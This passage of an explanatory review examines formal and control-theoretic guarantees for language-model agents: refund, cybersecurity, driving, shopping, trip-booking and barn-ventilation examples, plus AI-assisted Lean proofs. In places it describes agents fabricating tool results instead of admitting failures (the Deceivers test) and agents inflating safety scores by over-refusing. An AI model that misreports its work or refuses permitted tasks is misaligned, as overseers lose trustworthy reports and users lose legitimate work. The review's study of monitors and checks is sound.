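| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93.7%, 96.6% | 88.0%, 92.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7%, 95.0% | 95.2%, 94.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 83.7%, 94.9% | 86.7%, 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0%, 97.1% | 91.4%, 94.9% |

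Security improved for all four models, but it's unclear whether the code still worked correctly. The paper defines the pass rate as the share of compiled programs that produce the expected output. However, GPT-3.5's pass rate without reflection, 88.0%, equals 22 out of 25, and 22.0 is the average number of programs that compiled. The other pass rates match the compilation figures almost as closely, so they may show only how often the code compiled. The security figures also conflict with the compilation figures, since an average of 23.4 of GPT-3.5's programs reportedly both compiled and were secure, but only 22.0 compiled.

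### What "convergence" means in these systems

Neither system has a convergence proof. CyberCorrect stops when its error score settles, when an answer returns to an earlier version, or after three rounds. Only the three-round limit guarantees that it stops. Allowing a fourth round lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 79.6%, so three rounds are a sensible limit for these problems. Wu and colleagues describe control theory as a "design vocabulary", not a source of formal guarantees.

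They also use the score to measure overshoot, which they describe as a correction that makes the answer worse. They count an overshoot when the score rises by more than 0.1. CyberCorrect overshot in 8.2% of problems, compared with 13.9% for the best competing method. A revision that made a right answer wrong but left the model more confident wouldn't count as an overshoot.

In Reflection-Driven Control, convergence means that the examples retrieved from memory stopped becoming more similar to the new code. Over five rounds, the average similarity rose from 0.85 to 0.98 and then levelled off. The rounds used the same 25 scenarios, so by the second round the memory could already contain solutions to those tasks. A shop's agent would keep receiving new complaints, so its similarity scores might never rise in this way.

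The share of vulnerabilities that the model fixed ranged from 84% to 92% over the five rounds, averaging 88.8%, and didn't rise along with the similarity. This suggests that one round of reflection brings most of the benefit. But about one in nine unsafe programs remained unsafe, and stopping those from running would require a separate check.

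## Case studies of agents built with partial proofs

Some developers build such a separate check into the agent and prove properties of that check. In each of the following systems, a theorem covers one part, and a language model or a person handles the rest. How useful the theorem is depends on what the designers left to the model or person.

### A catalogue of permitted actions

*Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for teams that defend company networks. The agent adjusts the settings of software that watches the company's computers for signs of an attack. Attackers adapt to those settings, so the researchers model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other then chooses its best reply. An attack graph shows how an intruder could get from one part of the network to another. The value of the game is the attacker's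 expected payoff, which the defender wants to keep low.

Deterministic tools calculate the attacker's best reply, update the estimate of the network's state and trace paths through the graph. The model chooses an action, but the interface accepts only actions from a finite catalogue.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, and Lean has checked it with no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. It shows that the defender can steer the system and infer its state from the available sensor data, and that an intelligent attacker can push the system only a limited distance off course. Two corollaries extend this to any controller and any attacker that choose from the catalogues.

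An invented example shows how the argument works. Let V be the attacker's payoff, currently 100. The catalogue has three actions, which leave 70%, 80% and 90% of V, and the attacker's worst catalogued reply adds 2. Whatever the model chooses,

V(next) ≤ 0.9 · V(now) + 2

so V eventually falls to about 20 or less. The proof only has to check three actions against a finite list of replies.

This removes semantic variability from the proof, because even a muddled or self-contradictory explanation can lead to only three actions, and a finite list always has a worst case. Semantic variability still affects which action the model picks. The proof covers both a model that always picks the best action, which brings V down to about 7 in the example, and one that always picks the worst, which leaves V near 20.

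The experiments show the same difference between stability and performance. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the controller, the attacker's expected payoff was 59% lower than with a simple deterministic strategy, and the result was identical in 40 runs at four temperatures. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within the catalogue in another 40 runs but settled on worse values. The 59% reduction is therefore a test result for one model, while the theorem also covers Haiku and would cover a program that picked catalogue entries at random. Even with Sonnet, 40 identical results are compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 7% of runs ending differently.

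Prinos and colleagues also checked their claims on 282 attack graphs from real companies, and the claims held by a wide margin. This check is valuable because most papers on the stability of agents never test their conditions on real systems. The graphs may not be fully independent, since Horizon3 (2026), the security company behind the research, reports that they came from 161 organisations.

The weakest assumption is that an intruder will choose only from the attacker's catalogue, since software can enforce such a limit only on the defending model. If an intruder uses a technique that isn't in the catalogue, or reaches a machine that isn't in the graph, the added 2 in the example might really be 50. Horizon3 advertises the system as "provably stable for live production environments", but the proof supports this only as far as the model of the network and its attackers is accurate. A low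 payoff for the attacker also doesn't show that employees can still do their work, since settings that blocked every program would lower the payoff too.

The agent can only take actions listed in the catalogue. If the best response to a new attack is to disconnect one server, and that isn't listed, the agent can't do it, however clear the evidence. A refund agent's catalogue might contain "refund one item", "refund the order", "ask for a photograph" and "refer to a person". This would cover the cracked kettle but not a partial refund for a scratched one. The shop could add more entries, but it would have to check each of them, and a single bad entry could invalidate the bound. The catalogue also wouldn't stop the agent from choosing "refund one item" for an unjustified complaint.

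### A learned safety value

An action can be harmless in itself but lead to a situation in which nothing can prevent harm any more. *From Refusal to Recovery*, by a team from Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, presents a guardrail that tries to recognise such actions and replace them. It starts from a margin ℓ, which is negative when the system has failed. For a car, ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the road. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The safety value is

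V(z) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

where z is the agent's record of what it has read and done. V is the margin at the worst future moment if the guardrail does its best from now on. A similar number, Q(z, a), gives the value after the agent takes action a. If Q is positive, the guardrail allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the highest Q.

One of the team's shopping carts holds seven items worth $469.89. The budget is $50, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. If the margin is counted only at checkout, the best plan is to remove the five most expensive items. That leaves two that cost $14.47 and $16.99, so V = 50 − 31.46 = $18.54. If the agent first removes the $14.47 item, it can still finish with $40.94 in the cart. If it then removes the $16.99 item, the lowest total it can reach is $57.95, and V is −$7.95. An exact guardrail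 would block this second removal, even though it makes the cart cheaper.

If V is exact and outcomes are predictable, a system that starts with a positive value never fails, because every action the guardrail allows or substitutes keeps the value positive. The states with positive values form Ramadge and Wonham's largest safe set, and V also assigns each state a number.

The team's guardrail, ReGuard, estimates Q with a one-billion-parameter language model trained by trial and error in a simulator. In the driving test, each system steered a simulated car past obstacles using only a text description of the scene, except a reference system that had access to the car's true position.

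| System | Reached the goal | Hit an obstacle or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Reference with true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard did very well for such a small model, but a failure rate of 18.8% is far from a guarantee. Its monitor flagged only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail, while a sound monitor would flag all of them.

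Learning weakens the guarantee in several ways. One is that nobody has a bound on the error of a neural network that reads text and estimates Q. If the error were known never to exceed some ε, the guardrail could allow only actions with an estimate above ε, and the proof would still hold.

The training method also changes the quantity that the network learns. The exact equation isn't a contraction, so standard learning methods don't apply to it directly. The team instead uses

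Q = (1 − γ) · ℓ + γ · min(ℓ, V_next)

where ℓ is the margin after the action, V_next is the best value from there on, and γ is a number below 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an action leaves the car 10 metres from an obstacle, but from there it can't avoid a collision, so V_next is −1. The exact value is −1, but the formula gives 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1. The guardrail would allow the action. Even a perfectly learned value can therefore be too optimistic, though the error shrinks as γ approaches 1.

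The equations also average over random outcomes. If an action has a 90% chance of leading to a value of +10 and a 10% chance of leading to −5, the average is 8.5, and the guardrail allows the action despite the 10% risk of failure.

In the shopping test, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within the budget. GPT-4o did the same without special training, and three Llama models, also without special training, kept four or five within it. Eight carts are too few to show much. For this task, a few lines of code that sort the prices would compute V exactly and keep every cart within the budget where that is possible. A learned value makes more sense where nobody knows how to write code that computes V.

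The team's stronger finding is that detection and recovery have to be compatible. When they combined a monitor that recognised only immediate collisions with a separate recovery policy, success hardly improved, because the warnings came too late. Recovery was also harder when the guardrail could only give advice. Advice reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4% with a simulated driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with a driver who ignored advice unless it sounded urgent.

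The method needs a simulator that reports harm correctly. A simulator for the refund agent would have to identify which complaints are justified, and the shop can't write down how to do that.

### Requirements translated into Dafny

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the record of what an agent did against formal rules. A model breaks the user's request into small facts. Ordinary code looks up the facts it can find in structured data, such as prices, and a model answers yes-or-no questions about the rest. A model also translates the requirements into rules in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, which uses a solver called Z3 to check whether the facts satisfy the rules.

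In the paper's introductory example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds, "If flying, hotel must start on arrival day." The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The total is within the budget, but the system rejects the trip because it violates

flying → check-in ≥ arrival

The verdict is right, but the formula doesn't match the request. The hotel stay must start on the arrival day, so the formula needs an equals sign instead of ≥. With ≥, a solver working correctly would approve a stay that starts on 19 March, and the traveller would have nowhere to sleep for three nights.

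Other examples in the paper change meaning in translation. For an email that promises a $1,000 prize, the plan prohibits clicking a link without warning the user about a scam, but the corresponding rule in the Dafny code is about encouraging the user without a warning. The plan also lists "scam", "phishing" and "warning" as signs that the agent gave a warning, so a simple word search would count "this is not a scam" as a warning. For sharing customer data outside the company, one formula requires both a warning and a request for confirmation, while another requires only confirmation. Either rule could be sensible, but a proof can't determine which one the company wants.

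Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of the system's remaining errors come from breaking down requests and extracting facts, and that formal verification alone can't solve this.

The system was also used in a correction loop. An agent attempted tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a test of safe behaviour with tools. The agent then received the Dafny rules, the violations and an explanation, and tried again.

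| Agent | Safety score at first | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7% | 99.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 34.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 30.8% | 49.4% |

These are large gains. Feedback from ordinary model judges, prompted with examples or told to reason step by step, brought Claude to 83.5% and 85.5%. (The paper's introduction states that no such judge produced an improvement, which contradicts these figures.)

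The 99.8% is the share of runs that another language model, ShieldAgent, judged safe, not the share proved safe. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the rules and extracted the facts as well as running the agent, so it corrected itself using feedback based on its own reading of each task. An agent can also raise its safety score by refusing more often. Refusal is the right response to about 40% of the benchmark's tasks, but the score doesn't show whether the agent still completed the others.

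FormalJudge did better than a plain model judge at judging other agents' records on all three test sets. The evidence from VitaBench, a set of delivery and travel tasks, is weaker because the reference answers came from frontier models that included Claude Opus 4.5, the judge under test. The evidence from Deceivers is better. For that test set, the researchers broke an agent's tools and checked whether it admitted the problem or made up a result. FormalJudge was right in 90% to 97% of these cases, depending on the agent, and the plain judge in 61% to 71%. But one of FormalJudge's main formulas for deception is "a tool failed, the agent gave a substantive answer, and it disclosed no problem", which almost repeats the researchers' rule for labelling the cases. The result shows that the method works well with a good specification, but not that a model can find one.

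The proofs also contribute less than the paper suggests. Dafny can prove that a program is correct for every possible input, but here it applies rules to the recorded facts of a single run, which amounts to evaluating a formula made of "and", "or" and "not". Ordinary code would give the same answer, and in the Deceivers experiments the researchers had Dafny translate its programs into Python for speed. FormalJudge beat a judge that wrote its own Python checks by 15 to 22 percentage points on Deceivers, but this advantage probably comes from asking narrow, well-chosen questions.

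### Generate, check and retry

Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, gives a theory of the common design in which a model writes code and fixed software tests it. An "action pair" consists of a generator, which is the model, and a guard, such as a syntax check or a set of tests. The workflow moves to the next step only when the guard accepts the draft. After a rejection, the model receives the failed draft and the error message.

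Two guarantees hold for any model: later steps never build on a draft that the guard rejected, and the workflow stops after a limited number of attempts. To prove that the workflow is likely to succeed, Thompson needs the same kind of assumption as Li and colleagues' regret theorem: every attempt has at least a chance ε of passing, whatever has failed before, so R attempts all fail with probability at most (1 − ε)^R. For K steps to succeed together with probability δ, it is enough to allow

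R ≥ ln(1 − δ^(1/K)) / ln(1 − ε)

attempts per step. For five steps and a 99% target, this means 9 attempts per step if ε is 0.5, and 59 if ε is 0.1.

Thompson treats a model that learns nothing from its errors as the worst case, and expects feedback to raise the chance of success. But the experiments, with 13 small models and 50 trials per task, show that retrying with feedback can do much worse than making independent attempts. Phi4-Mini wrote a correct caching program in 60% of single attempts, so three independent attempts would succeed about 94% of the time. With feedback and up to three retries, it succeeded only 58% of the time, so its retries apparently almost never worked. By contrast, StarCoder2 15B never solved a password task in one attempt but solved it in 66% of trials with feedback.

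Retrying also makes a lenient guard a bigger problem for weak models. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of being wrong and still passing the tests. If the model writes a correct program 60% of the time, about 1.6% of the accepted programs are wrong. If it does so only 10% of the time, the share rises to about 9%, and allowing more retries doesn't reduce either figure.

In another experiment, the models wrote the tests as well as the code. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B passed Thompson's fixed tests for a password checker in every trial with feedback, but never passed its own tests on a password task. Many of the models' tests specified the wrong result, such as the wrong order of error messages, so even a correct program could fail them. A test that is too lenient would be harder to notice, because it lets a wrong program pass. Thompson concludes that a model can't be its own source of truth, and recommends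 that a person check the tests before the model writes the code.

### Selectors in process control

Industrial plants often have several controllers that compete for the same valve or fan. Engineers settle these conflicts with selectors, such as a MAX selector, which passes on the highest value it receives. In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (2026), Nogueira and Skogestad keep this structure but replace the individual controllers with language-model agents. Each agent looks after one quantity, and an orchestrator combines their proposals.

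Suppose one agent in a barn proposes a fan speed of 20% to control the temperature, and another proposes 60% to keep the air clean. A MAX selector always picks the higher number, so it runs the fan at 60%. It receives only the two numbers, so the agents' explanations can't affect the result. Nogueira and Skogestad therefore call the system safe in the sense that it resolves every conflict deterministically, whatever the models output.

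The selector's guarantee assumes that the proposals are sensible. If the air-quality agent misreads its data and proposes 10%, the selector runs the fan at 20% and the air gets worse, even though the selector has worked correctly. An engineer could add a fixed minimum of 30% as another input so that the fan never runs more slowly than that. Somebody would still have to choose the minimum, and too much ventilation could chill the animals in winter.

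Nogueira and Skogestad tested the design on the ventilation of a dairy barn, in a four-day scenario with weather from different seasons. Every five minutes, small Qwen models running on a single consumer graphics card made a decision and recorded a reason for it. In one variant, fixed rules combined the proposals. In another, Claude acted as the orchestrator at a slower pace. In that variant, the guarantee can hold only for conflicts that fixed rules still decide. The test shows that such a system can run and leave a readable log, but a four-day scenario for one barn provides little evidence about rare failures.

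*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) instead tests a model's proposals on a simulated copy of the plant. This can catch a bad setting that a selector would let through, but only if the simulation reveals the problem. The paper reports that its gate can miss a disturbance at its onset and has trouble when a required value lies exactly on a safety limit.

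### Cheaper proofs

Formal proofs have long been too expensive for most software, but AI systems are now changing that. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also covered these proofs, and Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both come with Lean versions.

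In *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, Thakker (2026) estimates that formal proof has become about 10,000 times cheaper. The estimate compares the 17 hours OpenAI needed to verify a proof in Lean with an older figure of 40 hours per textbook page. It is rough because it compares a computer's running time with human labour.

Proving a property of a refund gate should be far easier than proving either of these results. A developer could ask a model to prove that the budget code never overspends, however many requests arrive at once, and ask for a new proof after every change. This would make gates like Amin's, which admit a change only with a valid proof, more practical.

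Lean's acceptance of a proof still needs interpretation. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends several tests for code written by AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reduces them to four questions: whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the intended theorem, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the program that checks each proof. The last question matters because Lean's developers had to fix such a bug in 2026. The day after Alpöge released the code, the Lean community certified that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Lean's mathematical library.

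Software can do most of the work of answering the last three questions, but people have to judge whether the formal statement says what they mean. Mathematicians agreed on how to state the Riemann hypothesis without having a proof, but a shop has no agreed formula for a justified complaint. Even the much simpler hotel rule can be formalised incorrectly. If its formula is missing an equals sign, the traveller won't get a room until somebody notices the mistake, even if the proof is flawless and easy to produce.
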